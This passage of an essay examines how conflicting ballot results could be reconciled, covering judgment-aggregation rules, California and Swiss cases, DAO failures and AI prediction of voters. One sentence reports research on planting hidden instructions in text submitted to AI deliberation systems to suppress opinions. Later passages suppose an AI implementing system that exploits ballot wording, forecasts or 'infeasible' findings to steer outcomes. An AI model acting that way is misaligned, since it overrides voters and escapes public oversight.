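Errors in predicting individual choices can partly cancel out when the goal is only to learn what a group thinks. The researchers calculated each proposal's "win rate", the share of comparisons in which people chose it. The choices of a random 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions of more people's choices raised this to about 75 percent. When the sample included a quarter of the participants, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

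All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and college graduates' choices more accurately than those of non-graduates. Some models also changed their answer when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Errors do not cancel out if they favour one side, so a government that filled in missing votes this way could misread some groups more often than others without this showing in the totals.

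The study first appeared in 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. Its 267 volunteers were also not representative of Brazil, and they were asked only which of two policies they preferred, which does not show whether they would vote yes to both, one or neither.

In later work, Gudiño-Rosero and other colleagues studied parties instead of citizens. They built AI agents from the records of Swiss lawmakers between 2003 and 2023 and had each party's agents discuss twelve projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The resulting statements often covered more of a party's internal views than its official communications did, mainly for parties of the left and centre. Gudiño-Rosero also studied how people could attack such systems by submitting text with hidden instructions to the AI, for example to suppress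 some opinions, which they could not do on a yes-or-no ballot.

### Votes that run as computer code

Some organisations already carry out the results of votes without a human official. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, members hold tokens that give them votes, and programs on a blockchain manage the money. A proposal often includes the program that will carry it out. If the proposal passes, the program runs exactly as written.

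In September 2021, token holders of Compound, a lending service, approved a change to how it distributed reward tokens. The new program contained a small error that let some users claim far more than they were due. The error put about $80 million in tokens at risk at first, and more soon afterwards. Compound's developers quickly noticed the problem, but nobody could stop the payments. A correction had to go through the same review, voting and delay as any other change, which took about a week.

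The instruction was unambiguous because the voters had approved an exact text, but it did not do what they expected. The waiting period meant to protect users from bad decisions also delayed the repair.

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency, suffered a more serious failure in April 2022. An attacker submitted proposals to transfer Beanstalk's funds, one of them presented as a donation to Ukraine. The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a few seconds, used it to obtain more than two-thirds of the votes, and triggered an emergency rule that let such a majority pass a proposal one day after it was submitted. The program transferred all of Beanstalk's funds as instructed. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept less than half.

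When Beanstalk reopened that August, a group of trusted people had to approve and carry out each decision by hand. Other organisations have kept automatic execution but added ways to stop it. In 2024 the Ethereum Name Service, which provides readable names for blockchain addresses, gave a small security council the power to cancel a harmful proposal during the delay after a vote. In 2025 Lido, which pools cryptocurrency deposits, began letting depositors who object to an approved decision lengthen the delay before it takes effect. If enough of them object, they can block the decision until they have withdrawn their money.

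Unlike a democracy, these organisations let people buy votes, or borrow large numbers of them for a few seconds. They also deal mainly with money, and users who dislike a decision can usually leave. An AI system, unlike a simple program, might have noticed that Compound's payments made no sense. But it could have helped only if it had the authority to stop carrying out something that voters had approved.

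### Parties that promised to follow online votes

Several parties have promised that their representatives would follow the results of online votes on the decisions facing a parliament or council. Demoex won a seat on the council of Vallentuna, near Stockholm, in 2002, and its councillor voted as members decided on the party's website. It kept the seat at the next two elections and then joined a national party for direct democracy, which has never entered the Swedish parliament. The Partido de la Red ran for the Buenos Aires city legislature in 2013 with a similar promise. It won about 1 percent of the vote and no seats, and its founders later developed voting software. Flux, an Australian party founded in 2016, planned to let people trade their vote on one bill for more influence on another. It never won a seat and lost its federal registration in 2022.

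Candidates who offered an AI as the representative have not done better. Gudiño-Rosero notes that an "AI Mayor" in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, won 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022. That campaign did not promise to follow a vote on each question, so its failure is weak evidence about this proposal.

These defeats show that few people chose such parties, not that the method produces bad decisions. Even Demoex's success was a limited test, because a single councillor can vote for more spending one month and lower taxes the next without causing a crisis. The other councillors still have to agree on a budget.

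Italy's Five Star Movement is the only one of these parties to have governed a country. In January 2014, when it was in opposition, nearly 25,000 members voted online on whether its senators should support abolishing the crime of illegal immigration. The founders who led the party had argued against abolition, but about 64 percent voted for it, and the senators followed the members.

But the party never put every bill to its members. In government, its leaders used online votes mainly to approve agreements they had already negotiated. Members backed a coalition with the right-wing League in 2018 and one with the League's centre-left opponents in 2019. In February 2021 they voted on whether to join a government under Mario Draghi. The question described a government that would create a powerful ministry for the environment and defend the party's main achievements, rather than simply asking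 whether members supported Draghi. About 59 percent voted yes.

Some of the party's members of parliament voted against the new government anyway, and the party expelled many of them. Those expelled kept their seats, because Italy's constitution leaves members of parliament free to vote as they choose. Later that year the party also broke with the company that ran its voting platform, after a dispute over unpaid fees and control of the membership data.

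## Rules that turn conflicting results into a consistent set

A government that expects conflicting results can adopt a rule beforehand for reconciling them. The implementing system then applies that rule instead of choosing which result to disregard. Some of these rules come from law, because courts often face conflicting statutes, and others come from research on judgment aggregation.

The example of the 100 voters is a useful test of rules for resolving conflicting results. The voters approved higher pensions by 66 votes to 34, rejected a tax rise by 64 to 36 and banned new borrowing by 70 to 30. The government could not carry out all three results.

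Reversing any one result removes the conflict, but it also gives one minority of voters exactly what they asked for. If pensions stay as they are, the 34 who wanted no extra spending get their plan. If taxes rise, the 36 who wanted tax-funded pensions get theirs. If the government may borrow, the 30 who preferred loans get theirs.

### Six rules applied to the pension vote

Under California's constitution, if provisions of two approved measures conflict, "those of the measure receiving the highest affirmative vote shall prevail" (as quoted in *Taxpayers to Limit Campaign Spending v. Fair Pol. Practices Com* (1990), a decision of the Supreme Court of California). The rule does not apply to the tax rise, which was not approved. Without the tax rise, the government must borrow to raise pensions, so the pension rise conflicts with the borrowing ban. The ban has 70 yes votes and the pension rise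 66, so the ban cancels the pension rise.

A court might not see a conflict here, because neither text mentions the other and the legislature could look for another tax. The rule would apply only if the AI carrying out the votes treated the budget as part of the law.

Legislatures usually follow a different rule, under which the later law prevails. A California statute applies this rule to laws from the same session, unless the later law provides otherwise. In 1943, for example, the state's legislature amended two sections of the penal code. One section made other prison terms run alongside a life sentence, and the other made the term for an escape begin only when the prisoner would otherwise have gone free. The sections conflicted only when someone serving a life sentence escaped. A court applied the later one to those prisoners and left the earlier one in force for everyone else.

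If the 100 voters banned borrowing and then approved the pension rise, the rise would override the ban and the government could borrow to pay for it. If they voted on the ban last, pensions would stay as they were. The timing of the tax vote would make no difference, because rejecting a proposal enacts nothing. Whoever set the timetable could therefore choose between these two outcomes, as long as the order didn't change how people voted. However, it might change some votes. If voters had already rejected the tax and banned borrowing, approving the pension rise would mean taking out loans. The 30 would vote for that and the 34 against it, so the 36 who wanted higher pensions but no debt would decide the result.

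Another rule accepts results in order of majority size and reverses any that conflict with those already accepted. Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2015), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, call it the ranked agenda rule. It treats a rejection like any other result, so the order here is as follows:

1. Accept the borrowing ban, which 70 voters supported.
2. Accept the pension rise, which 66 supported. The government can still pay for it with taxes.
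3. Consider the refusal of the tax rise, which 64 supported. It conflicts with the two results already accepted, so reverse it and raise taxes.

The government could instead choose the consistent combination with the fewest disagreements between voters and results, or equivalently the most agreements. For a combination c, the score is

A(c) = N(1, c) + N(2, c) + … + N(m, c)

where N(j, c) is the number of voters whose answer to question j matches the one in c. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) calls this the median rule and notes that researchers have also published it under several other names.

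| Plan | Pensions | Taxes | Borrowing | Total agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pensions, paid for with taxes | 66 | 36 | 70 | 172 |
| No extra spending, taxes or debt | 34 | 64 | 70 | 168 |
| Higher pensions, paid for with loans | 66 | 64 | 30 | 160 |

The other four consistent combinations score 140 or less. The contradictory combination would score 200, but the rule excludes it. Taxes therefore rise under this rule too, although 64 voters voted against the tax. When reversing any single result would remove the conflict, both rules reverse the one with the smallest majority.

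These rules can differ when a conflict involves more results. Lang and colleagues give an example with 17 voters, which still works without one unrelated question. Suppose a city must pay for any new tram line with either taxes or loans.

| Proposal | 6 voters | 4 voters | 7 voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram line to the north | Yes | Yes | No | Approved, 10 to 7 |
| Tram line to the south | Yes | Yes | No | Approved, 10 to 7 |
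| Ban new borrowing | Yes | No | Yes | Approved, 13 to 4 |
| Raise taxes | Yes | No | No | Rejected, 11 to 6 |

If the city accepts results in order of majority size, it accepts the borrowing ban and the refusal of higher taxes, and then has to drop both tram lines. Dropping the lines loses six agreements, three for each line, while raising taxes loses only five, so under the rule of fewest disagreements the city builds both lines and raises taxes. If the ballot had asked a single question about both lines, dropping them would have lost only three agreements, and taxes would not have risen. An official who prefers trams to low taxes could therefore get the trams built by splitting one proposal into two.

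A variant chooses the set of results that leaves the voter who disagrees with the most results disagreeing with as few as possible. It would help the 49 people who lost on all 20 questions to a bloc of 51, because each side could win ten. But Lang and colleagues show that it can overrule majority results that were already consistent. For the 100 voters, it produces a four-way tie, and one of the tied options is to raise taxes, leave pensions alone and allow borrowing, a combination nobody wanted.

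Courts sometimes decide the premises by majority and deduce the rest. The three judges in the contract case would then find the defendant liable, since majorities found a valid contract and a breach. This is natural when the law defines one question in terms of the others. The pension ballot has no such definition, and the choice of premises settles everything:

- If taxes and borrowing are the premises, the government cannot pay for higher pensions, so they stay as they are.
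- If pensions and borrowing are the premises, taxes have to rise.
- If pensions and taxes are the premises, the government has to borrow.

Lang and colleagues point out that the method needs someone to decide beforehand which questions are premises. A finance minister might choose the question about revenue, while a pensioner might choose the one about pensions.

The most cautious rule keeps the status quo wherever results conflict. Pensions and taxes would stay where they are, and the government could still borrow. Nobody voted for that combination, which has only 128 agreements. The rule avoids choosing one group's plan over the others', but it disappoints the two largest majorities.

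### What happened when Californians approved two rival laws

In June 1988, California voters approved two measures on campaign money. Proposition 68 limited contributions to candidates for the state legislature and offered them partial public funding if they accepted spending limits. Proposition 73 limited contributions to candidates for all state and local offices and banned public funding. Proposition 73 received more votes.

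Officials then disagreed about how much of Proposition 68 had survived. The legislature's lawyers concluded that none of it had. The Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's campaign finance law, compared the measures provision by provision and kept a few parts. The group that sponsored Proposition 68 sued to save more of it, and the Court of Appeal agreed with some of its claims.

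The Supreme Court of California overruled both the commission and the Court of Appeal in 1990. It held that only the measure with more yes votes takes effect when sponsors offer two measures as alternatives or when each measure comprehensively regulates the same subject. Courts may not add compatible provisions from the losing measure. If measures merely overlap, courts can still compare them provision by provision.

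Both measures had passed, but the totals did not show that the same people had voted for both. The majority's reasoning depends on this fact, which also casts doubt on premise 2. The campaigns had urged voters to choose between the measures, and combining the texts could create a law that nobody had proposed. Under Proposition 73, a state senator could receive $4,000 from one person over the four years between elections. The Court of Appeal's combination added Proposition 68's ban on contributions in years without an election, which cut the figure to $2,000, but did not include the public funding meant to make up for such limits.

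Justice Kennard dissented, arguing that the constitution refers to conflicting "provisions" and not to conflicting measures. Kennard would have used severability, the test that courts apply when part of a law is invalid and they must decide whether the rest can stand. A provision survives if it meets three conditions:

- The text still makes sense grammatically without the invalid part.
- The provision can still work on its own.
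- Voters would probably have adopted it if they had known that the other part would fail.

Under the last condition, judges must guess how people would have answered a question that was never on the ballot. An AI system could guess faster but would have no better evidence. The majority's approach avoids the guess but discards provisions that may have been popular and workable.

Kennard also thought a measure that loses to a rival should take effect if a court later strikes the rival down. Otherwise, people who had voted for both could end up with neither. This could have happened here, because a federal court had already blocked the main parts of Proposition 73. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the outcome, wanted the rule to apply only when both measures were valid, because he thought an invalid measure could not prevail over another.

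### Why the rule encourages countermeasures

Opponents of a popular proposal normally have to persuade a majority to reject it. If the rule is that the conflicting measure with the most yes votes prevails, they can instead put a conflicting measure on the same ballot and make it slightly more popular. A proposal with 60 percent support loses to a countermeasure with 61 percent, even if many people voted yes to both without noticing the conflict.

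A weaker version of the original proposal works especially well as a counterproposal. Suppose a city has no tourist tax, and each of its 100 voters prefers whichever option is closest to the amount they want. Fifteen want no tax, 30 want $1 a night and 55 want $3. Campaigners propose a $3 tax, and hotel owners respond by proposing $1.

| Voters | Tax they want | Vote on $3 | Vote on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
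| 15 | None | No | No |
| 30 | $1 | No | Yes |
| 55 | $3 | Yes | Yes |
| Total yes | | 55 | 85 |

Both proposals pass, and the $1 tax prevails, although 55 of the 100 voters prefer $3. People who want a large change will often accept a small one as better than nothing, but people who want a small change may reject a large one, so the smaller proposal gets yes votes from both groups. *Less Can Be More* (Gilbert and Levine, 2009) uses mathematical models of this kind to reach the general conclusion that the proposal with the most votes is not systematically the one closest to what the median voter wants. The rule can therefore produce outcomes that a majority opposes.

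The 55 could protect the $3 tax by voting no on the $1 tax. But they would have to know about the conflict, trust one another to vote the same way, and risk getting no tax if the $3 tax failed.

The other reconciliation rules do not solve this problem. Under the rule based on majority size, the city would accept the $1 tax first and then have to reject the $3 tax. The rule that maximizes agreements would also favor the $1 tax, since adopting only that tax produces 130 agreements, compared with 70 for adopting only the $3 tax. The problem arises because voters compare each tax with no tax on the ballot, but never compare the two taxes with each other.

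A charter amendment that San Francisco voters passed in 1910, quoted by Kennard, let officials declare that several measures had the same purpose. Voters then answered one question on whether they wanted any of the measures and another on which they preferred. If the 100 voters used this ballot, 85 would want a tax and 55 would choose $3. With three or more measures, a similar group of voters could split its support and lose, and officials would still have to identify the competing measures before printing the ballots.

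In *The California Constitution and the Counter-Initiative Quagmire*, Stein (1993) traces the tactic to the 1980s, when businesses began to answer citizens' initiatives with their own. In 1990, environmental groups proposed a broad law known as Big Green. Chemical manufacturers responded with a measure that covered only pesticides and advertised it as a pesticide safety law. Stein thinks judges should examine why sponsors wrote such measures. That might catch obvious sabotage, but it could miss a hotel owner who proposes a $1 tax, since the owner may sincerely think that $1 is enough.

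In 1990 the Supreme Court of California accepted the risk, raised by the parties, that opponents could defeat an initiative that an overwhelming majority had approved. The court replied that enforcing a mixture voters had never considered was an equally serious threat, and that the losing side could try again at a later election. Mosk was more worried about measures that hid their purpose from voters.

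Campaign donors can respond to this incentive. By 8 September 2026, according to IVN's *Guide to California’s Proposals for Independent-Minded Voters*, the main committee behind the two countermeasures to the billionaire tax had given $122.5 million to the campaigns for them. The leading contributions to the two committees that directly opposed the tax totaled about $40.2 million. Donors may have given more to the countermeasures partly because one offered lasting protection from taxes, as well as the power to cancel a rival measure.

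A countermeasure can also raise the share of the vote a proposal needs to pass. Ballotpedia (2026) describes a constitutional amendment that California legislators had planned to put on the ballot. It would have required any initiative that imposed a supermajority on future votes to pass by that same supermajority. The legislators withdrew the amendment in June 2026 as part of a deal with the business and taxpayer groups it was meant to stop.

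### Bans, permissions and the same opinions

Because the more-votes rule compares only approved measures, the wording of a question can determine whether an opinion counts. In the original pension vote, 64 people opposed higher taxes by voting no, so the rule did not compare their votes with those for the approved measures. If the ballot had instead asked whether to ban tax rises, and the same 64 people had voted yes, three approved measures would have conflicted: the borrowing ban with 70 votes, the pension rise with 66 and the ban on tax rises with 64. The rule would have dropped the ban on tax rises because it had the fewest votes, and the government could have raised taxes to pay for the higher pensions instead of leaving pensions unchanged, as it did under the original wording.

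Rewording the borrowing question has a different effect. Suppose the law already forbids borrowing, and the ballot asks whether to permit it. Thirty people vote yes and 70 vote no. The pension rise is then the only approved measure, so no competing measure can override it. But voters have rejected both ways of paying for it, and the rule does not resolve that conflict.

| How the ballot puts the questions | Approved measures | Outcome under the more-votes rule |
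|---|---|---|
| Raise taxes? Ban borrowing? | Pension rise (66), borrowing ban (70) | Pensions stay as they are |
| Ban tax rises? Ban borrowing? | Pension rise (66), ban on tax rises (64), borrowing ban (70) | Pensions and taxes rise |
| Raise taxes? Permit borrowing? | Pension rise (66) | Conflict remains |

No voter changed their mind between these ballots. Ranking results by majority size avoids the problem, because 64 people who oppose a tax rise count the same whether the question's wording requires them to vote yes or no. Choosing the set with the fewest disagreements also avoids it. An implementing system that wrote its own questions could easily exploit the more-votes rule by deciding which opinions to turn into approved measures.

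### Consistency and unanimous views

The two rules from law do not always produce a consistent set of results. In Switzerland, voters approved an extra pension payment and later refused the tax to fund it, so no other approved measure competed with the payment. Keeping the status quo has a similar weakness, since existing law may become unaffordable. Deciding the premises first works only if no combination of answers to them can conflict.

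Ranking by majority size and minimising disagreements always give a consistent set, because both consider only combinations that the government can carry out. Lang and colleagues also prove that neither rule changes the majority results when those are already consistent, so a government could adopt either one without changing the outcome of an ordinary ballot.

Most of these rules can overturn a unanimous vote. Suppose three voters all want higher pensions and a ban on borrowing, but one would fund the pensions with a land tax, another with a sales tax and the third with an income tax. Each tax fails by 2 to 1, which leaves no way to pay for the pension rise. The pension rise and the ban each have three yes votes, so the more-votes rule has to break the tie by cancelling one of them. If the later vote prevails, the earlier one is cancelled. A government that takes the results on borrowing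 and taxes as premises cannot raise pensions, and one that falls back on the status quo does not raise them either.

If the government instead takes the results in order of majority size, largest first, it accepts both unanimous results and then has to impose one of the taxes. Lang and colleagues prove that this rule always keeps unanimous answers. Those answers come first in the order, and they cannot conflict because every voter's consistent ballot contains all of them.

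Minimising disagreements also keeps both unanimous results here, since imposing one tax reduces the number of agreements by only one. But it can overrule a unanimous vote that conflicts with many narrower majorities. Suppose three voters all support a borrowing ban, and the ballot also covers schools, hospitals, roads and police. For each service, it proposes higher spending and two possible taxes, whose revenue can go only to that service. Two voters want the spending but support different taxes, and the third opposes all three proposals. For each service, the spending passes by 2 to 1 and both taxes fail by 2 to 1.

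Keeping the ban on borrowing means reversing one result for each service, which loses four agreements with voters' answers. Lifting the ban loses only three, so the government borrows even though every voter voted against it.

| Rule | Outcome for the 100 voters | Always consistent? | Always keeps unanimous answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More yes votes | Pensions stay as they are | No | No |
| Later vote | Depends on the timetable | No | No |
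| Majority size | Pensions and taxes rise | Yes | Yes |
| Fewest disagreements | Pensions and taxes rise | Yes | No |
| Premises first | Depends on the choice of premises | Only if the premises cannot conflict | No |
| Status quo | Pensions and taxes stay as they are, borrowing allowed | Only if existing law still works | No |

Minimising disagreements has an advantage over ranking by majority size. If the eastern and western halves of a country vote separately and the rule gives both the same single list, it also gives that list when all the votes are counted together. Ranking by majority size could give a different list. None of the ten rules that Lang and colleagues compare has this property and also respects unanimous views.

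### Voting strategically

Small groups can sometimes change an outcome by voting against their real opinions. Under the majority-size rule, the 100 voters get higher pensions and higher taxes. Suppose three of the 30 who preferred loans would rather have no pension rise than pay more tax. If they vote no on pensions, support for the rise falls to 63, below the 64 who refused the tax. The rule then applies the vote against the tax before the vote on pensions, so pensions stay as they are. The same three votes also change the outcome under the fewest-disagreements rule, where leaving pensions alone now wins by 171 agreements to 169.

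Under the more-votes rule, changing the outcome takes five voters. If five of the 36 who wanted tax-funded pensions vote no on the borrowing ban, the ban has 65 votes and the pension rise, with 66, cancels it. If taxes and borrowing are the premises, changing the outcome requires defeating the ban outright, which takes 21 voters. The example exaggerates the difference because its three majorities are close in size. But under a rule that compares majorities, a few changed votes can alter the outcome even when the majority on each question stays the same.

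Under most of the rules that Lang and colleagues compare, including majority size and fewest disagreements, a voter who switches to a particular answer and changes nothing else cannot make that answer lose. This safeguard is limited, because the switch can still change the result on another question. The three loan supporters therefore gained nothing on pensions by voting no there, but used that vote to affect taxes.

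*Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) explains that manipulation has no standard definition and offers three. The pension ballots show why defining it is difficult. A loan supporter who gives up the pension rise to avoid the tax gains only if they care more about the tax than the rise, and their sincere ballot would not have shown which mattered more to them.

Strategic voting can also be hard to plan. In *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014) found that the problem of influencing the outcome when the premises come first is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. This might discourage some manipulators, but it is weak protection because the finding concerns the hardest cases. A campaign with good polls and a computer could easily have found the three votes in the pension example.

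### Calculating and explaining the outcome

Anyone who can read vote totals can apply the more-votes rule to two conflicting measures, but minimising disagreements may take far more work. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* shows that, for the rules it considers, finding the outcome is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, and it looks for kinds of ballot that make the task easier. A computer can easily check every combination of answers to twenty questions, but a hundred questions allow about 10 to the power 30 combinations. Software can often find the best one without checking them all, though this isn't guaranteed.

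Ranking results by majority size is simpler than minimising disagreements, once officials have fixed an order for ties. The system goes down the list and checks each result once against those already accepted. A citizen could follow the steps by hand and find exactly where the system made a mistake. Minimising disagreements is easy to describe, but with a long ballot, citizens would have to rely on a computer to establish that no better combination exists.

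All these calculations start from a list of conflicting results, and compiling it may be the hardest part. Experienced lawyers disagreed about which provisions of Propositions 68 and 73 could take effect together. Budget conflicts are even harder to identify because they depend on forecasts. If an implementing system predicted that economic growth would pay for the pensions, there would be no conflict and none of the six rules would apply. If it predicted a recession, one of the majorities would lose. Whoever wrote the forecast could therefore decide the outcome, however carefully the government had chosen its rule.

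### What the rules cannot recover from the ballots

List and Pettit's theorem implies that any rule that always gives a complete and consistent answer must sometimes overrule a majority. The ballots may not contain the information needed to choose well which majority to overrule.

For the 100 voters, the majority-size and fewest-disagreements rules both lead to higher pensions and higher taxes. Whether a majority would prefer this to leaving pensions alone depends on the 30 who wanted loans. Each plan gives them one of the three answers they chose, either higher pensions or no tax rise. The tax-funded plan would win a direct vote by 66 to 34 if these voters care more about pensions, but lose by 64 to 36 if they care more about taxes. The ballots are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only these ballots must give the same result in both.

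## Whether to act, ask again or hand the decision back

The 100 voters who disagreed about pensions, taxes and borrowing gave the government three results that it cannot carry out together. Their ballots do not show which result a majority would give up, so somebody has to decide. An implementing system could take one of five courses:

- carry out each result literally, as far as possible
- apply a rule that people fixed before the vote
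- infer what the voters meant and act on that
- put a further question to the voters
- return the matter to a legislature or a court

The central objection to letting the system choose is that it would be making law. If it raises taxes, it overrules 64 of the 100 voters, and if it leaves pensions alone, it overrules 66. People accept such decisions from legislators because they can vote them out, and from judges partly because judges must give reasons and higher courts can overturn their rulings. An AI system doesn't have this kind of standing unless someone grants it.

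The objection also applies to doing nothing, as the shrinking Swiss pension fund shows. All five courses of action therefore produce law of some kind, but they differ in who authorises the choice and how easily people can reverse it.

### The Swiss immigration vote of 2014

Swiss politicians have already faced this problem. On 9 February 2014, 50.3 percent of voters approved an initiative "against mass immigration" from the right-wing Swiss People's Party. It added article 121a to the constitution, under which Switzerland must control immigration through quotas and give its own citizens priority for jobs. The article also forbids new treaties that conflict with these rules. The initiative gave the government three years to renegotiate existing ones and parliament three years to pass an implementing law.

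Switzerland already had a treaty with the European Union on the free movement of persons, which rules out both quotas and national preference. Maiani and Boillet (2017), in *EU-Swiss free movement and “stop mass immigration”*, call the constitutional article and the treaty irreconcilable. Ending the treaty would also have automatically ended several other important agreements under a “guillotine clause”.

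The Swiss government asked the EU in July 2014 to amend the treaty, and the EU refused (Müller 2017, *Immigration policy*). Meanwhile, the government concluded that the new article prevented it from extending free movement to Croatia, and the EU shut Switzerland out of its research programme. The government then proposed quotas for EU citizens that would apply only if immigration passed a threshold.

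Parliament chose a milder measure, the law of 16 December 2016, which sets no quotas for EU citizens. It requires employers in occupations or regions with above-average unemployment to report vacancies to the public job centres and interview suitable candidates. The lower house passed it by 98 to 67 with 33 abstentions, and the upper house by 24 to 5 with 13 abstentions, according to Le News' *Swiss to avoid EU clash as immigration bill passes final hurdle* (2016).

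The People's Party called this a breach of the constitution, and the constitution's text supported that claim. The government conceded that the law did not fully give effect to the article. Some lawyers argued that parliament could read the article in a way that fitted the treaty, but Maiani and Boillet reply that the article's wording does not allow this. No court could correct the law, because Swiss courts must apply federal laws, even those that conflict with the constitution.

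Yet Maiani and Boillet also think parliament had practically no other choice. The courts give the treaty priority over federal laws, so they would have refused to apply quotas to EU citizens. Article 121a did not require the government to end the treaty. Müller adds that voters had backed the agreements with the EU five times and independent immigration controls only once. Before the vote, the initiative's campaigners denied on their website that it sought to end those agreements. A year later, the party's parliamentary leader was prepared to accept the end of free movement.

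The voters had not decided between quotas and the treaties. Among those who voted yes, 56 percent thought the initiative would not endanger the treaties, but four in five said they would put immigration control first if they had to choose. Since the yes vote was 50.3 percent, those four in five made up about 40 percent of everyone who voted. Unless many no voters agreed with them, there was no majority for quotas if they meant losing the treaties.

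### Did later votes bear parliament out?

Switzerland voted on closely related questions three more times, in 2018, 2020 and 2026. The 2018 result comes from JURIST's *Switzerland voters reject Swiss law supremacy referendum* (2018), and the turnout from Cardiff EDC, a European documentation centre. The 2020 figures come from the Swiss government, and the 2026 figures from Lavanchy's *Analysis of the Swiss vote against capping the population at 10 million* (2026).

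| Vote | Proposal | Yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Immigration quotas and priority for Swiss citizens | 50.3% | 57% |
| November 2018 | Let the constitution prevail over treaties | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| September 2020 | End free movement with the EU | 38.3% | 59.5% |
| June 2026 | Keep the population below 10 million until 2050 | 45.2% | 58.9% |

The 2020 vote is the best evidence in parliament's favor, because voters then faced the choice that the 2014 text had left out. The yes share was also close to the 40 percent that the earlier survey answers implied. The 2018 vote is weaker evidence because that proposal covered all kinds of treaties, so voters could have rejected it for reasons unrelated to immigration.

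The 2026 initiative filled the gap in the 2014 text by stating what would happen if milder measures failed. According to *Popular initiative*, the Swiss government's guide to the vote, parliament and the government would have had to act once the population passed 9.5 million. At 10 million, Switzerland would have had to end the treaties that contributed to the growth, including, after two years, the one on free movement. Switzerland had about 9.1 million residents at the end of 2025.

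Voters said no again, but by a smaller margin than in 2020, even though the People's Party, by Lavanchy's account, fought alone against the left, the centre-right and business. The winners then disagreed about what the result meant. The Socialists read it as support for human rights and stable relations with the EU, while the liberal FDP demanded action on asylum.

These votes support parliament's guess about what the public would choose, but parliament made that guess in 2016. If voters had ended free movement in 2020, the same law would now look like four years of obstruction. In 2018, 56 percent of citizens were dissatisfied with how parliament had carried out the 2014 vote, and only 27 percent were satisfied.

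Voters could remove members of parliament and challenge the law, two checks that an AI system would lack. Anyone who gathered 50,000 signatures could force a referendum on the law. The People's Party declined to try. Nenad Stojanović, a Socialist who supported the law, did try because he hoped a popular vote would give it more legitimacy, but the campaign did not collect enough signatures.

### Carrying out the text

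Supporters of literal execution argue that voters decide what the state does, and that nobody gave the system power to edit the texts they approved. If the effects are bad, they say, voters will see what they asked for and can change it, but they won't learn from bad decisions that the system quietly softens. In Switzerland, literal execution would have meant quotas for EU citizens by February 2017, however the EU responded.

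Officials cannot carry out every vote literally when results conflict. Switzerland could not apply quotas to EU citizens and also honour a treaty that forbids them, so whichever text officials acted on first would have prevailed. Some actions are also very hard to undo. Voters can repeal a quota by themselves, but they would need the EU's agreement to restore the treaties.

A literalist can narrow the claim and reply that the system should carry out exactly what voters approved when the results do not conflict and a later vote could reverse the effects. That seems right for most ordinary results, and it would stop the system from using disagreement with a result as an excuse not to act. Conflicting results would still have to be handled by some other method.

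### Applying a rule fixed in advance

A rule fixed in advance is less open to the objection that the system is making law. If the public adopts the rule before anyone knows which results will conflict, nobody can shape it to favour a particular policy. The system then only calculates the outcome, so the public has made the law.

Often, however, everyone knows which conflict is coming. Under the rule proposed by the Swiss initiative of 2018, the constitution would have prevailed over any conflicting treaty, and the government would have had to renegotiate the treaty or, if that failed, leave it. After the 2014 vote to limit immigration, it was easy to see that this could end free movement with the EU.

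A rule that the later approval always prevails can also give odd results over time. Under that rule, the 2014 article would have overridden the treaties that voters had endorsed before it. The 2020 vote would not have restored them, because rejecting a proposal enacts nothing. Quotas would have stayed in force after 61.7 percent of voters had refused to end free movement.

One reply is to let the public choose the rule and change it. Bachmann and colleagues discuss the related problem of how much weight to give each group's preferences in AI development. They want people to settle such questions democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advice. A council could test rules on many invented conflicts, which would make it harder for members to see whom each rule helps.

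But no rule applies until somebody declares a conflict. Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale of democratic control in which officials carry out a binding decision unchanged "unless a pre-established process finds it infeasible". If the AI system carrying out the decision also ran that process, it could avoid any result by calling it infeasible, so a court or an independent office would have to confirm the finding.

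### Inferring what voters meant

Ballots are crude, and judges and officials already interpret what voters approve. Supporters of inference argue that software with enough information about each person could do this better. A good model of the 30 of the 100 voters who preferred loans might show whether they care more about pensions or taxes, and the government could then do what a majority would have chosen.

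Prediction errors matter most when the majority is narrow. Suppose a share s of voters would vote yes. A model correctly predicts a fraction a of these people, and a fraction b of those who would vote no. The predicted yes share is

s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

where the second part counts the no voters whom the model mistakes for yes voters. If the model is 77 percent accurate for both groups, about the best figure in the Brazilian experiment, a real yes vote of 50.3 percent appears as 50.2 percent. The errors have shrunk the majority without reversing it.

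If the model is 77 percent accurate for yes voters and 77.4 percent for no voters, the predicted yes share falls to just under 50 percent and the wrong side wins. Better models do not remove the danger, since at 95 percent accuracy a gap of a little over half a percentage point would still be enough to reverse the result. The models in the Brazilian experiment predicted liberals' choices better than conservatives', so unequal accuracy is a realistic worry. A vote as clear as the Swiss one in 2020 is much safer, because at 77 percent accuracy for yes voters the gap would have to exceed ten points to reverse it.

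Officials could measure the errors by asking a random sample of people how they would really vote. They would need about 107,000 people to get the margin of error down to 0.3 percentage points, and a government that can reach that many might as well hold the vote.

Even a perfect prediction might lack the authority of a cast vote. Voting is something a person does, after a campaign in which other people had the chance to change their mind. A prediction relies on what the model's makers knew about that person beforehand, and it could count people who would have stayed at home. Observers would also have no ballots to recount and no actual answers against which to check the predictions.

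Inferring voters' wishes looks more defensible as a way to choose the next question to put to the public than as a basis for acting, because a mistake would waste a question instead of imposing an unwanted tax. Defenders of acting on inference can cite legislators, who guess at their constituents' wishes every day, but voters can dismiss a legislator who guesses badly. They can also cite Hidalgo's digital twins, which would act with their users' permission, but one person's permission does not cover their neighbours.

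### Asking in advance

Switzerland has a procedure for one common kind of conflict. When citizens propose a constitutional change, parliament may put its own alternative, called a counter-proposal, on the same ballot. Voters then answer three questions, which the legal database Omnilex reproduces from the law on political rights:

1. Do you prefer the initiative to the present law?
2. Do you prefer the counter-proposal to the present law?
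3. If both pass, which should become law?

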